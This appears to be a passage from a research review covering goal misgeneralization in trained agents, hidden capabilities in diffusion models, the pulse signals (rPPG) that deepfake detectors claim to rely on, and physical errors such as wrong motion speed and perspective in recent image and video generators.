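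The agent behaved consistently across random seeds, so copies can agree on a property that the data left open. This complicates the use of random-seed experiments. The training method can favour the same answer every time, perhaps because that answer is easier to learn.

Slightly more varied training data largely removed the error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The original agent could therefore have learned the right goal, but its training did not favor that goal over the wrong one.

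Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how often training levels must distinguish the right goal from a wrong one. If each level gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score can therefore return an agent with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. In their experiments with a simulated mouse in mazes, ordinary training taught the right goal only when such levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in a third.

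The true goal in these games is a weakly constrained property. The theorem suggests that ten times as many levels of the same kind would give the agent no more to gain from the right goal, because α would stay the same. More training would help only if it brought the agent closer to the best possible score, which makes ε smaller. A developer can also raise α directly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of that score. In one game, this produced the right goal even though such levels made up only 1% of the original mix.

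A model's choices need not be random even when training leaves them open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between in training. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using some of that agent's choices. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history.

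An unscored property can be good evidence of how a model was trained, even if it is poor evidence of whether the model learned the real process. The details may not generalise, however. Brown and Young's agents mostly went by shape rather than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line in a similar maze mostly went by colour. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

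### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

All of these tests depend on getting a model to show what it has learned. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, show that this can fail even in a very simple image generator. They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never encountered. They checked each model repeatedly during training, using three methods:

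- an ordinary prompt that specified the size and colour;
- an exaggerated prompt that asked for a stronger blue than any in training;
- a direct change to the model's internal activity, which added the component for "blue".

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either of the two stronger methods, all five runs produced them from about 6,000 steps. No method worked before then. The stronger methods probably did not create the ability, because if they had, they should have worked earlier too.

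If one of these models draws the wrong picture before 6,000 steps, it is therefore reasonable to conclude that it has not learned the concept. After 6,000 steps that conclusion is false, although an ordinary prompt can still produce the same wrong picture. Park and colleagues found a longer delay with photographs of celebrities. Over 2 million training steps, a model never learned to draw women with hats when asked, but changing its internal activity produced them from about 500,000 steps.

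How fast the models learned a concept depended on its concept signal, Park and colleagues' term for how much the image changes when that concept changes. Models learned colour sooner when the red and blue differed more, and size sooner when the large and small circles differed more. This fits the spectral-bias law for diffusion models.

Ambiguous training data delayed learning further. People seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so a model may treat redness as part of being a strawberry. To imitate this, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue one. With every prompt intact, the model drew it correctly. As they removed the word from more prompts, its triangles became purple, then red. When half the prompts lacked the word, three of five runs still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated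 prompts worked in all five after about 1,000.

A similar problem may affect the orbit experiments, because fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the test on the real solar system. For the inner planets, the forces the fine-tuned model predicted had almost no correlation with the true ones, and sometimes it predicted that the sun repels a planet. A probe that left the model unchanged recovered the forces on the same planets with a correlation above 0.85. The paper concludes that the model had encoded the correct physics and that fine-tuning destroyed this encoding.

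Vafa and colleagues could reply that they set out to test what a model builds on when it learns something new, and that knowledge destroyed by fine-tuning is of little use for that. This is fair, but it narrows their result to the claim that the orbit model did not use Newton's law when it learned new tasks. It leaves open whether the model had encoded the forces in some form.

### From toy models to large ones

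These experiments are most useful as counterexamples. A single orbit model is enough to refute the claim that near-perfect prediction always requires learning the true law, as is a single image generator for the claim that a model lacks any ability it does not show. But neither shows how often the same thing happens in large models. The numbers are also specific to their set-ups. Park and colleagues' main models drew pictures 32 pixels wide, and Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

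Some evidence comes from slightly more complex systems. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined a TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 control tasks and found no significant correlation between its performance on a task and how accurately it predicted the results of its actions (−0.11, p = 0.56). Experiments with video models of several sizes, trained on simple physics, test the effect of scale more directly.

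The orbit model received only coordinates, but large language models train on text that states Newton's law outright. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions from a planet's orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so a model could have known the law and failed because it did not recognise that the law applied. Naming the quantity in the prompt would have helped to distinguish this kind of failure from not knowing the law.

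## The pulse in synthetic faces: measurements and tests of detectors

The pulse is one of the few unscored properties of realistic video with a known right answer. Realistic video has no simple rule like Newton's law to check a model against, but a sensor on the finger or chest can record a person's heart rate during filming. If someone then makes a fake from the video, researchers can look for the original pulse in it.

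### From blood to a heart rate

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so skin reflects slightly less light when it holds more blood. Software for rPPG turns this into a heart rate in five steps:

1. Find the face in every frame and choose an area of skin, such as the cheeks.
2. Average the red, green and blue values over that area. Over time, these averages form a colour trace.
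3. Combine the three colours into a single trace in a way that cancels changes in the lighting.
4. Remove frequencies at which hearts don't beat. Studies typically keep about 0.7 to 4 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), or 42 to 240 beats per minute.
5. Find the strongest frequency that remains. A peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute.

A common way to combine the colours is CHROM, short for chrominance. It divides each colour by its own average over the clip, which gives R, G and B, and then calculates

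X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

trace = X − αY

where α is the standard deviation of X over time divided by that of Y. If a lamp brightens and all three colours rise by 1%, X and Y also rise by 1%. In that case α is 1, and the change cancels out. If only green changes, X and Y move in opposite directions, so the subtraction makes the change larger. A pulse affects green more than red, so it survives. But so does any other unequal change in the colours, including flicker that a video generator adds by accident.

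The last step returns a heart rate for any video, even one of a brick wall, so a plausible rate is weak evidence of a pulse. Researchers therefore compare the result with a reading from a sensor on the body where they can. They also calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the trace near the true heart rate with its strength at other frequencies. At 0 decibels (dB) the two are equal, and below that there is more noise than pulse. Studies define "near" differently, so their ratios cannot be compared.

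Detectors of fake video usually pass the trace, or features of it, to a classifier that learns to separate real from fake, without first calculating a heart rate. If the trace is unfiltered, the classifier also receives all the frequencies outside the heart-rate range.

### Where a fake could get a pulse

*SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of synthetic videos of people for testing detectors, distinguishes fakes that alter part of an existing recording from those generated from a text prompt or a single photograph. Of these sources, only a recording can supply the fake with a pulse.

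| Kind of fake | What the generator starts from | Possible source of a real pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | A real video, in which it replaces the face | The person in the original video |
| Motion transfer, or reenactment | Images of one person and a driving video of another, whose movements it copies | Either person, if the generator uses enough of the recording |
| Talking face | One photograph and a soundtrack | None |
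| Fully generated video | A text prompt, sometimes with a photograph | None |

A generator in the last two rows would have to produce a pulse itself. Most early research was on face swaps, which can inherit one.

### The claim that fakes have no heartbeat

In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci and colleagues claimed that fakes do not preserve biological signals across the face or over time. For pairs of real and fake videos, they first measured how well the colour traces from different parts of each face agreed. The traces agreed better in the real video in 99.39% of comparisons on a test set of 150 pairs. Judging a single video is harder, and a simple classifier did so correctly about 75% of the time.

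Ciftci and colleagues did better by dividing the face into 32 patches, arranging the traces as an image and training a small neural network on these images. A version that also included the frequencies in each trace correctly classified 96% of videos in FaceForensics, a standard collection of altered faces, and 91.07% of the 142 videos they gathered online. The same kind of network did little better than chance on ordinary pictures of the faces, and they took this as evidence that the biological signals were responsible for the accuracy.

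The comparison shows that colour traces are useful for finding fakes, but not that the heartbeat is the useful part of them. One way to check would have been to run the detector on the background. The researchers did not run it on whole frames because, they wrote, "there is no biological signal in the background". If the detector had still found fakes using only the background, that would have shown that colour traces can reveal fakes without a heartbeat.

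Other researchers built on the same idea. *DeepRhythm* (2020) amplified the small colour changes in a face before passing them to a neural network. In *DeepFakes Have No Heart*, Boccignone, Bursic and colleagues (2022) used the complexity of the heart-rate signal, partly so that people could understand how the detector reached its results.

The slogan in that title can stand for three different claims, and the evidence for one does not establish the others:

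- **Fakes lack a pulse.** Testing this requires measuring the pulse in fakes, preferably against a sensor.
- **Detectors work by finding that lack.** This is a claim about the detectors, and could be false even if every fake lacked a pulse.
- **The lack shows what the generator learned.** This requires a generator that had to produce its own pulse and could have learned to do so.

### Measurements of the pulse in fakes

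Six of the seven people who wrote *DeepFakes Have No Heart* soon published doubts about the approach. In *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) took eight uncompressed videos of people wearing a finger sensor and used a free tool to put each person's face on every other person's video. They then made heavily compressed copies of both the original and the face-swapped videos.

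In the uncompressed videos, swapping the face weakened the pulse but did not remove it. With POS, an alternative to CHROM for combining the colours, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 2.2 dB (98% interval 1.9 to 2.5). In the compressed copies, real and fake videos did not clearly differ, because the real ones had also lost most of their signal. Standard collections of fakes consist largely of compressed video, so a failure to find a pulse there may be due more to compression than to the generator.

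Researchers in Berlin used much better footage in 2025. They filmed twelve people in a studio at 2448 × 2048 pixels and recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG) for some of them. They made 858 face swaps from this footage with their own method and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time. Their software measured colour changes in the face and in two background patches, then subtracted the background signal to reduce noise.

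The fakes had realistic heart rates, which came from the original footage, called the driver video. Heart rates estimated from the videos differed from the sensor readings by an average of 1.80 beats per minute in real videos, 1.85 in the researchers' own swaps and 3.24 in the DeepFaceLive swaps. The rate in the fakes also tended to rise and fall with the rate in the driver video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the researchers' own swaps and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. This is more convincing than matching averages, which would not prove much because most people sitting in a studio have a heart rate between 60 and 90.

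This is good evidence that face swaps can carry a pulse inherited from the original video, but it's less clear which pixels carry it. In the Berlin group's own method, the area of replaced skin stopped about 15 pixels short of the usual boundary on each side, so some original skin may have remained inside the area they measured. The generated part could also have copied the pulse, since the software builds each new face from the corresponding frame of the original.

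Older fakes gave less consistent results. In FaceForensics++, an expanded version of FaceForensics, the correlation between a fake's heart rate and its driver's ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. The signal in that collection was so noisy that some heart rates were implausible even for the real people, and there were no sensor readings to check them against.

The Berlin group concluded that a single heart rate for the whole face can no longer be used to detect a good fake, and proposed checking local blood flow instead. Blood reaches different parts of a real face at slightly different times, which creates a pattern of small delays and differences in strength that a face swap might disturb. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on maps of these patterns had an AUC of 0.874. AUC measures how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

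Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, compared face swaps with motion transfer. They used 198 recordings of 81 people, all with sensor readings, and made 594 fakes of each kind. A neural network trained to recover pulses then estimated the heart rate in every video:

| Video | Average error in beats per minute | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with the sensor's frequency spectrum |
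|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 | 2.31 dB | 0.820 |
| Face swap | 5.70 | 0.28 dB | 0.702 |
| Motion transfer | 12.51 | −4.59 dB | 0.341 |

The swaps again kept much of the original pulse. The error for the swaps was larger than in the Berlin study, but so was the error for real videos, probably because the recordings had only 640 × 480 pixels.

The result for motion transfer is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared each fake's pulse with that of the person whose face they animated, and treated the driving video only as a source of movement. Any pulse that leaked in from the driving person would have counted as an error. The average error of 12.51 beats per minute is roughly what unrelated heart rates would produce. If resting heart rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 beats per minute, two people chosen at random differ by about 12.4 on average. So the original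 pulse was mostly gone, but the measurements don't show whether the fakes had no pulse or the wrong one. Comparing each fake with a different person's sensor readings would have given a useful baseline.

### What the detectors respond to

D'Amelio and colleagues also tested which frequencies in the colour trace a detector needs, by giving the method from *DeepFakes Have No Heart* either the heart-rate frequencies alone or everything except them. In uncompressed video, the method detected fakes better without the heart-rate frequencies. In heavily compressed video, the result generally reversed. They suggest that face swapping leaves flaws at other frequencies, which compression smooths away. They could not entirely rule out a biological explanation, because breathing and other bodily rhythms also affect the trace.

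*FakeCatcher*, the first detector paper, had contained a similar hint. The Berlin group points out that the paper's experiments separated real videos from fake ones better with frequencies of 4.68 to 15 Hz than with those of a human heart. Even the bottom of that range would be a heart rate of about 280 beats per minute.

These results concerned face swaps, in which an inherited pulse could cause a detector to make errors. Talking-face fakes should be the ideal case for a pulse detector. In July 2026, Harraq and Aldwairi tested a detector on fakes from seven talking-face generators (*Physiological Signals as a Forensic Modality for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection*, an early version of *PulseGuard*). They used RhythmFormer, a neural network built for the purpose, to extract a pulse waveform from each video, then trained a small classifier on the waveforms. The classifier had an AUC of 0.806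 on people who were not in its training data.

They interpreted this result physiologically. The AUC was 0.985 for a generator called Real3D-Portrait, whose waveforms looked like noise, and they wrote that here the detector "simply identifies the absence of physiological periodicity". The AUC was only 0.690 for another generator, IP-LAP, whose waveforms were smooth and regular, and they suggested that IP-LAP happened to produce a plausible pulse. They called the difference between generators the paper's main theoretical contribution.

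In Harraq and Aldwairi's tests, an older pulse detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, had an AUC of only 0.622 on talking faces, compared with its published 0.999 on face swaps. If it relied on a missing pulse, talking faces should have been easier for it than face swaps. Harraq and Aldwairi attributed the low score to the age of its training data and its poor method of finding faces.

By November, Harraq and Aldwairi had changed their minds, writing in *Pulse or Provenance?* that their earlier work "did not establish that the discriminative content was cardiac". They had found that a plain CHROM trace of the face separates talking-face fakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.998, while RhythmFormer's waveforms reach 0.869. If the fakes were detectable because they lacked a pulse, the cruder estimate of the pulse should not work better. IP-LAP's supposedly lifelike pulse had made its fakes hard to detect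 with RhythmFormer, but the CHROM trace detects them with an AUC of 0.990. DeepFakesON-Phys did no better when given Harraq and Aldwairi's own crops of the faces, so its face finder was not the problem.

To find out what the crude trace contained, they took the first 160 frames of every video, so that real and fake clips had the same length and position, and trained the same small classifier on different parts of the signal. These are the AUCs for CHROM:

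| Kind of fake | Face | Background | Heart-rate band, 0.7–4 Hz | 4–12 Hz | Face, frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.521 |
| Reenactment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.505 |
| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 0.496 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.504 |

On talking faces and reenactments, the background is as useful for detection as the face. The detector fails when the frames are shuffled, so it must be using changes over time, and the faster changes are more useful than those at heart-rate frequencies. The background is much less useful on face swaps and FaceForensics++, which leave real footage around the face. This pattern fits an error that the generator adds wherever it draws new pixels.

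The heart-rate band alone still separates talking faces well, at 0.943. A defender of pulse detection could therefore say that the detector uses the pulse along with other things. Harraq and Aldwairi tested this by altering the traces of the talking-face and real clips and running the trained detector again:

| Change to the traces | Share of the altered clips that the detector then got wrong |
|---|---|
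| No change | 2.0% |
| Add a synthetic pulse to fakes | 2.5% |
| Remove 0.7–4 Hz from real videos | 3.7% |
| Remove everything above 8 Hz from fakes | 97% |
| Add 12–12.5 Hz flicker to real videos, at the level found in fakes | 99.8% |

Adding a synthetic pulse as strong as the heart-rate signal in real videos made almost no fakes look real to the detector. Removing the heart-rate band from real videos caused fewer errors than removing an equally wide band at higher frequencies, which caused errors in 9.0% or 15.7% of clips. The detector relied mostly on flicker close to 12.5 Hz, the highest frequency that 25-frame-per-second video can contain. At that frequency, the colour shifts one way in one frame and back in the next. The range from 12 to 12.5 Hz held 26% of the signal's power in the talking-face fakes and 1.4% in the real videos.

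This is much stronger evidence than the AUCs alone, because it shows how the detector's decision changes when only the pulse changes. It applies less well to RhythmFormer, where removing the heart-rate band from real videos caused 13.7% of them to fail, compared with 5.1% and 1.4% when the other bands were removed. Detectors built on RhythmFormer may therefore use the pulse somewhat, though they were the least accurate of the four kinds tested.

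### Making a fake of the same video

Real and fake videos in a collection can differ in many ways besides the faces. To control for this, Harraq and Aldwairi made a fake from each of 199 real videos. They used the reenactment program LivePortrait to animate the first frame of each video with the movements from the rest. Each fake had the same person, scene and motion as its original, and they encoded both files the same way.

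The detector could still tell the two apart. The AUC was 0.830 when the animated face was pasted back into the still first frame and 0.931 when LivePortrait generated the whole area around the face. A second program gave 0.767 and 0.896. These fakes also had excess fast flicker, though less than the fakes in the collection.

When LivePortrait instead rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC fell to 0.582, and the uncertainty interval (0.465 to 0.707) included chance. Both procedures used the same program to draw the face, so drawing alone does not explain the flicker, which appears when a program animates a still image. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that small colour errors in one generated frame are unrelated to those in the next, so the colour changes erratically. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the inside of a generator.

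The experiment was small, with 32 to 34 test clips of each kind, and only LivePortrait could do the frame-by-frame version. The fakes in the collection also had far more flicker near the frequency limit than those made for this experiment, so some of that flicker probably comes from other steps in their production.

### Detectors of where a video came from

In another experiment, Harraq and Aldwairi tested a detector only on real videos. They had trained it on real videos and talking-face fakes from Celeb-DF++, a collection built around 59 celebrities. The detector labelled 99.1% of real videos from FaceForensics++ as fake, but only 1% of real YouTube videos that the makers of Celeb-DF had gathered in the same way as their celebrity videos.

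So the detector had mostly learned to recognise one collection of real videos. If it had been checking for a heartbeat, it should have accepted real people from another collection. Detectors that don't look for a pulse can have the same fault. One built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, labelled 86.0% of the same real videos as fake.

Overlap between training and test data can hide such faults. In one set-up, a weak detector that combined pulse and lip features had an AUC of 0.929 on fakes from a generator not used in its training. But some of the real test videos were also in its training data. When Harraq and Aldwairi tested it only on people absent from training, its AUC fell to 0.634.

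They recommend six controls for any detector that claims to use physiology:

- Run it on the background and on whole frames. If it works equally well there, it does not need skin.
- Shuffle the frames. If it still works, it is using something other than change over time.
- Report results separately for heart-rate frequencies and for the rest.
- Cut and encode real and fake videos in the same way. On FaceForensics++, taking real clips from anywhere in a video but fake clips only from the start raised the AUC from 0.694 to 0.901.
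- Test it on real videos from other sources.
- Keep everyone who appears in the test out of the training data, including both people in a face swap.

The list omits the test of adding or removing a pulse to see whether the verdict changes, which may be the most direct control in their own paper.

Yang and colleagues' detector passes some of these tests by design. Its real and fake videos come from the same recordings, and nobody appears in both training and test data. On face swaps it had an AUC of 0.893 when it used only features from the pulse-recovery network. But Yang and colleagues do not report results for backgrounds or shuffled frames, and another of their results raises the same suspicion. The best single measure of how far the recovered pulse differed from the true pulse, as recorded by a sensor, separated swaps from real videos with an AUC of only 0.655. The gap could exist because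 a trained classifier can use many more features than one measure. It could also exist because the network's features contain traces of the swapping software that have nothing to do with the pulse.

*FakeCatcher* remains partly untested. Harraq and Aldwairi's classifiers resemble the published pulse detectors, but the only published one they could run was DeepFakesON-Phys. *FakeCatcher* compares many patches of the same face, and differences between them might reflect some real physiology that is lost in an average over the whole face. Even so, after these results, high accuracy is no longer a reason to think that a detector has found a missing heartbeat.

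### What a missing pulse would show about the generator

A face swap can carry over the pulse from the original video, so whether the pulse is kept or lost doesn't show what the generator learned about blood. Researchers can also change a pulse on purpose, as in *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, so a correct pulse may come from a separate editing step.

Talking-face generators are a better test, but nobody has established that their output lacks a pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi say they showed only what the detectors use. A realistic pulse from these generators would be surprising, given how little it affects the training loss. Their design may also prevent one. Harraq and Aldwairi describe such a program as drawing every frame from the same photograph plus a predicted movement. If only the movement changes from frame to frame, the program has no obvious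 way to make still skin change colour in time with a heartbeat. A missing pulse would then result from the design, whatever the training data contained.

The flicker may be more revealing than the pulse. A wall in a real video keeps nearly the same colour from one frame to the next, which is a much simpler regularity than a heartbeat, yet these generators get it slightly wrong. The error seems fixable, so it doesn't show that generators cannot learn stable colour. The face swaps in the original Celeb-DF collection came from a process designed to reduce flicker, and the CHROM detector separated them from real videos with an AUC of only 0.604.

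Fully generated video would be the fairest test of the claim about learning, because the large models that generate it train on a great deal of real footage and must produce every pixel themselves. But no published study appears to have directly measured the pulse of people in text-to-video clips.

The closest study is probably Jędrasiak and Bijoch's *Physiological and morphometric biomarkers for synthetic media detection* (2026). They analysed 46,371 clips and report that 25% of the fakes were fully generated video. For each measurement, they set a threshold based on real videos and counted the clips beyond it. The variation between heartbeats was abnormal in 36% of the fakes and 14% of the real videos. The agreement between pulse signals in different parts of the face was abnormal in 35% of the fakes and 15% of the real videos.

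Jędrasiak and Bijoch's claim that the fakes' signals confirm "the absence of natural hemodynamic pulsations", meaning the colour changes caused by blood flow, is too strong for their numbers. Nearly two thirds of the fakes were within the normal range on each measure, and the results combine generated people with face swaps, which can inherit a pulse. The clips had no sensor readings, and many had been compressed several times. The study does not give separate pulse results for fully generated people, so these could be better or worse than the average.

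Researchers could not compare a direct measurement with a true heart rate, because a generated person has none. They could instead check whether the forehead and cheeks share one steady rhythm at a plausible rate, with realistic delays between them, and whether that rhythm is absent from the background. They would also need to check that a pulse can survive the generator's compression.

*SynthForensics* offers a partial starting point. Each of its prompts describes a real video, so every generated person has a real counterpart in a similar scene. But many of those real videos come from FaceForensics++, where the Berlin group struggled to find a reliable pulse even in real people. Studio recordings with sensor readings, like the Berlin group's own, would be better counterparts. Running the same prompts through several sizes of one generator would then show whether a pulse appears as the generator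 gets larger, which none of these studies tested.

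## Other physical errors across generations of image and video generators

Researchers have measured several other physical errors in both older and newer generators. A new version is usually larger than the old one but also has a different design and different training data, so the disappearance of an error is weak evidence about the effect of scale unless we know something about its cause.

### Blinking and the shape of faces

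*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) describes an attempt to detect fake videos by their lack of blinking. The fakes came from DeepFake, an early face-swapping program that learned faces from large collections of pictures. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each, so Li and colleagues estimated that a photo taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of showing a blink. The share in photos online is much lower, because people seldom post pictures of themselves with their eyes closed.

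The blinks in the original video, like a pulse, could have carried over into the face swap, but the program had few pictures of closed eyes to learn from. The fault was in the data, because a program that matched its training pictures perfectly would also have drawn open eyes. Adding pictures of closed eyes could fix it without a larger model, and missing blinks soon became a weaker sign of a fake.

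A lack of blinking was never strong evidence that a short clip was fake. Li and colleagues call it abnormal that one fake video goes six seconds without a blink. But if people blink at random moments, 17 times a minute on average, about 18% of six-second stretches of real video contain no blink. The paper's AUC of 0.99 is for telling open eyes from closed ones, not fake videos from real ones.

Badly formed faces have also become less common, at least in selected clips. *SynthForensics* measures this with software that looks for 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. In clips from recent generators, the software located all 68 points with high confidence in 88.6% of frames, compared with 89.1% and 93.2% in two collections of real video. In nine other collections of synthetic video, many with clips from older models, the figure was 50.9% at most. But people had checked every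 *SynthForensics* clip and replaced those with visible faults, so the result shows that recent generators can produce well-formed faces, but not how often they do. People also give lower ratings to output with distorted faces.

### Shadows and perspective

In a photograph, parallel lines such as the edges of a straight road appear to meet at a single vanishing point. Shadows from the same light source must also be consistent with one another. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated images follow these rules.

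They first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels of real photographs and of images from Kandinsky 3.0, a generator released in 2023. They then selected images on which this classifier did no better than chance, so that flaws in colour or texture would not reveal which images were generated. Only about 4% of the generated indoor images qualified.

Three new classifiers then received geometric information without the picture. One got the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines, and the third an estimate of how each part of the image was oriented relative to the horizon. On the selected images, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes, 0.84 for outdoor scenes and 0.80 for a mixture. The classifiers also worked on images from most of the other generators tested, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but failed on those from DeepFloyd.

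These results show that generated images differ geometrically from real photographs, but some of the difference may not be error. Many of the real outdoor photographs came from driving datasets, in which the camera is usually at about the same height. A generator with perfect perspective could still show scenes from other heights, and a classifier could learn to detect that difference. Sarkar and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on recent photographs from social media and other websites. For a few examples, they also published maps in which the classifiers focus on mismatched shadows and distorted walls. Measuring how far lines that should meet at a vanishing point miss it would test for perspective errors more directly.

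Sarkar and colleagues speculated that the solution would require "structural innovation in the generator" instead of more data. This forecast appears to be untested, since I found no published test of the same classifiers on generators from 2025 or 2026. *ControlVP* (2025) still reports buildings whose parallel edges converge at different points, but the generators it names are SDXL, Kandinsky 3.0 and PixArt, which Sarkar and colleagues had already tested.

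The nearest current measurement comes from *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses specialised vision software to estimate quantities such as depth, shape and scale from generated videos. Seedance 2.5, a recent generator from ByteDance, scored 52.2 out of 100 for geometric consistency. Two successive versions of Alibaba's open model Wan, 2.1 and 2.2, scored 50.6 and 49.2. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 52 does not mean that half the lines are wrong.

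Training probably constrains perspective only weakly. A window edge that misses its vanishing point by a few pixels adds little to the squared error, but it adds much more than a missing pulse does, because the contrast along the edge is much greater. If so, perspective errors should shrink with more training, even without the new designs that Sarkar and colleagues thought necessary.

### Motion at the wrong speed

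A video file specifies how many frames to show per second, often 24. If the movement in a generated clip matches footage recorded at 36 frames per second, playing the clip at 24 slows the movement to two thirds of its natural speed.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, built a network called Visual Chronometer to estimate the natural frame rate from movement alone. They trained it on real clips with known frame rates and on versions that they had resampled to other rates. On 4,000 real clips from separate sources, its estimates were off by 9% on average. They then used 100 prompts to generate clips of ordinary movement, with no mention of slow motion or time-lapse. These are some of the results:

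| Generator | Frame rate in the file | Estimated natural frame rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 24 | 46.5 | 99% |
| LTX-2 | 25 | 39.8 | 63% |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 24 | 32.4 | 45% |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 24 | 31.5 | 45% |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 24 | 28.6 | 35% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 24 | 33.7 | 44% |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 36.2 | 28% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 24 | 35.8 | 57% |

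On average, motion was too slow in all 17 set-ups that Gao and colleagues tested. The error fell from LTX-Video to LTX-2, stayed the same between the two Wan models and rose between the two Seedance models, though the Seedance models were different grades of product. A smaller version of Wan 2.1 had a lower error than the version in the table.

Visual Chronometer was trained on real footage, so its readings of generated motion could be wrong. But more than 15 people made 1,490 comparisons between original clips and versions with corrected speeds, and they generally preferred the corrected ones, which makes such errors less likely.

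Gao and colleagues blame the training data. Online videos include slow motion, ordinary footage and time-lapse, and developers usually train on all of them without labelling the speed. A generator that fits this mixture well will reproduce it, so the training loss doesn't favour natural speed. The fault lies in the data and sampling rate, and it isn't obvious how scale alone would fix it. Gao and colleagues suggest labelling every training clip with its true frame rate.

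They also suggest that LTX-Video may need little more than a different frame rate in the file, about 46.5 frames per second instead of 24. That would correct the average speed, but the natural frame rate varied between clips with a standard deviation of a third of the mean, so many clips would still be too fast or too slow.

### Frames that are too alike

Neighbouring frames in generated videos also tend to be unusually similar. In the 2026 conference paper *Training-free Detection of Text-to-video Generations via Over-coherence*, Brokman, Rachmil and colleagues used this to detect synthetic video without training a detector on any fakes. They used CLIP to turn each frame into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated the similarity between each frame and the next. If any pair was nearly identical, they scored the video by the similarity of its most similar pair. Otherwise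 they used the similarity of its least similar pair, which is high only if the whole video changes slowly.

They tested this on 54,400 videos, with fakes from 22 generators. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, depending on which collections of real and synthetic videos they compared. For the newest group of generators (HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video and Wan 2.1), it was 0.83 with one set of real videos and 0.86 with another. The AUC was no higher for the other groups, so this error had not faded in the newest generators.

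However, changing only the choice of real videos moved the AUC by 0.04 to 0.07, so the score partly reflects what the videos show. Brokman and colleagues warn that the method can also mistake real videos for fakes if the scene is static or the frame rate is very high.

Excess similarity between frames can coexist with the flicker that Harraq and Aldwairi found in talking-face videos, because that flicker consisted of slight changes in average colour, which need not affect CLIP's representation of a scene much. A clip with erratic motion can also contain similar frames, if it nearly freezes for a moment and then jumps. *TeDiO* (Tursynbek, Lao and colleagues, 2026) reports jittery motion and merging objects in Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX. It reduces these faults by adjusting how the models generate a clip, without further training, so at least some of the faults do not come from a lack of knowledge.

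Brokman and colleagues attribute the similarity to designs and losses that enforce smooth motion. *A Recipe for Scaling up Text-to-Video Generation with Text-free Videos* (2023) describes a generator with a loss specifically for coherence between frames, which helps prevent sudden colour shifts. Training such a system directly optimises for smoothness, so excessive smoothness may be a side effect of that loss.

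The speed error could also explain the similarity between frames. At two thirds of natural speed, an object moves two thirds as far between frames, which makes the frames more alike. Both studies include Wan 2.1, LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo, and all three produced slow motion. If the similarity disappeared when researchers compared real and generated frames separated by the same amount of natural time, it would result from the speed error rather than a separate failure.

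### Tests of physical laws

Benchmarks of physical laws test generators on events such as collisions, spills and falls. VideoPhy-2, from 2025, covers 200 kinds of action. According to *PhysOPSD* (2026), each clip gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for matching the prompt and one for physical common sense, and passes if both are at least 4. Newer tests use the same general approach but give conflicting results on how well current generators do.

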